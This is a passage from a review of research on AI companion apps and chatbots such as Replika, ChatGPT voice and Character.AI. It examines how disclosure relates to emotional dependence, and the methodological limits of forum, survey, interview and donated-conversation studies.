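Reverse causation can add to the error. Suppose many of the Replika users had a partner who left them shortly before they joined the forum. They downloaded Replika because of the break-up and kept writing about it for months, so the share of their posts that were lonely rose to 6%. The estimated effect is now (6 − 4) − (2 − 4) = +4 points, even though the loneliness came first and led them to Replika.

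Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends before people in the first group joined a Replika forum. This check would catch a long, steady decline in well-being but could easily miss a break-up in the last few weeks before joining. The method deals well with fixed differences between people and with events that affect everyone on Reddit equally.

Two features of the data add to the uncertainty. The researchers counted the "before" year back from a person's first post in a Replika forum, so it may include months when the person was already using Replika. They also collected each person's whole posting history, which seems to include posts in the Replika forums. A post there saying that Replika had helped with loneliness might have been counted as a lonely post.

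In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app. The change affected only Replika users, many of whom posted about their distress. For people who joined a forum around that time, the study may have measured the pain of losing a companion as well as the effects of having one.

HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* stresses that the findings do not settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad. The posts are better evidence that people who join Replika forums remain distressed than that Replika causes their distress.

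### How concentrated emotional use is

If emotional reliance affects mainly a small group, averages across all users will hide it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT looked for such a group in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs, such as affectionate language or requests for support, without anyone reading the text.

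Most of the sampled users used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The researchers focused on heavy users of the voice feature, defined as those who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Emotional signs were generally more common in these users' conversations than in those of randomly chosen voice users.

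The two groups' feelings about ChatGPT were more alike than their conversations might suggest. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. Heavy users also reported slightly more distress when its voice or personality changed, which is one of the few signs of emotional reliance in the study. The survey may have missed many of the most devoted voice users because it appeared only on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

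The study also compared voice and text chats in a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, and most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice. People who want an emotional conversation may choose to speak. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned people to voice or text at random, those who typed were instead more likely to share problems and seek support. Some of the gap may also reflect conversation length, because one emotional message was enough for a whole conversation to count as emotional.

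High use was correlated with signs of dependence on the platform, as in the trial, and it is just as unclear whether the use or the dependence came first. The data are from late 2024, before the better conversational models that people use now.

### Disclosure, memory and dependence in individual lives

Interviews can show how disclosure and dependence are connected in one person's life, but not how common that connection is. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 American adults who used companion apps, recruiting them mainly through Reddit and Facebook groups.

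One woman became curious about Replika because her friends used it. She said that "the fun and entertainment" motivated her and that the characters also helped her cope with loneliness. In her account, playful and emotional use are hard to separate. Another participant, whose partner had died, chose a celebrity character on Character.AI because its positive outlook resembled the partner's, and he said, "I share everything with her."

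Participants often opened up early, while still trying out the app, because they felt it would not judge them. Social penetration theory predicts that intimate disclosure comes later, once a relationship has formed. With a chatbot, some people may disclose intimate things first and become attached later, or not at all. This fits the idea that people confide in machines because they feel safe rather than close.

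Some participants later came to see the companion as a confidant they could not replace, and they dreaded losing it. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a progression from experimenting to bonding. But they interviewed each person only once, for an hour, so the order of events depends on participants' memories. Disclosure and dependence occurred together in these participants, but the interviews cannot show that one caused the other.

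Teenagers describe similar experiences. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to be by people aged 13 to 17. Teenagers wrote about finding comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing relationships, but also about neglecting friends and schoolwork. Some felt guilt, obligation or grief towards the chatbot even though they knew it was artificial.

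Namvarpour and colleagues argue that a companion seems like a partner in a relationship because it responds to what the user has just said, remembers earlier conversations, and has a recognisable personality. Memory turns separate chats into a shared past, so a forgotten detail or a change of model can feel like damage to the relationship instead of a technical fault.

This seems to conflict with the trials, in which memory had little or no effect on how people felt about the AI. The difference may be due to the trials' length, because after five days or a month a chatbot remembers little that a person could not easily repeat, while losing a year of confidences may hurt much more. If so, disclosure could slowly lead to reliance by building up a history that no other listener has, and short trials would miss this effect. Nobody has tested this idea by erasing some long-term users' histories,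 which would be hard to justify.

We cannot tell from these posts how many teenagers become dependent. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for terms related to attachment and overuse, and favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, so happy or indifferent users were much less likely to appear. The language model also missed about a quarter of the relevant posts in a test, and nobody confirmed the writers' ages.

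Researchers can use real conversations to check what people remember or choose to post. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by 110 companion users. They found behaviour related to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or letting the AI make important judgments, in 63% of the conversations but only about 10% of users' messages. They found evidence of harm in 10.5% of the conversations.

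Even these records seldom show a relationship developing. Of the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, half had histories covering less than about two and a half hours. Transcripts also omit what happens after the user closes the app, such as whether that person sleeps badly or stops seeing friends.

### Companion robots at home

The closest comparison for robots is the six-month home trial by de Graaf and colleagues. It offers useful evidence on the novelty effect but does not show whether people who confided in a robot came to depend on it.

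In one respect, though, the robot trial was better than most of the chatbot studies, because it included people who rejected the robot. Zhang and colleagues surveyed only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and Yuan and colleagues recruited from groups of enthusiasts. Both studies would have missed someone who confided in a companion for a week, felt foolish and deleted it. Without such people, we cannot tell what share of those who start confiding in a chatbot go on to rely on it.
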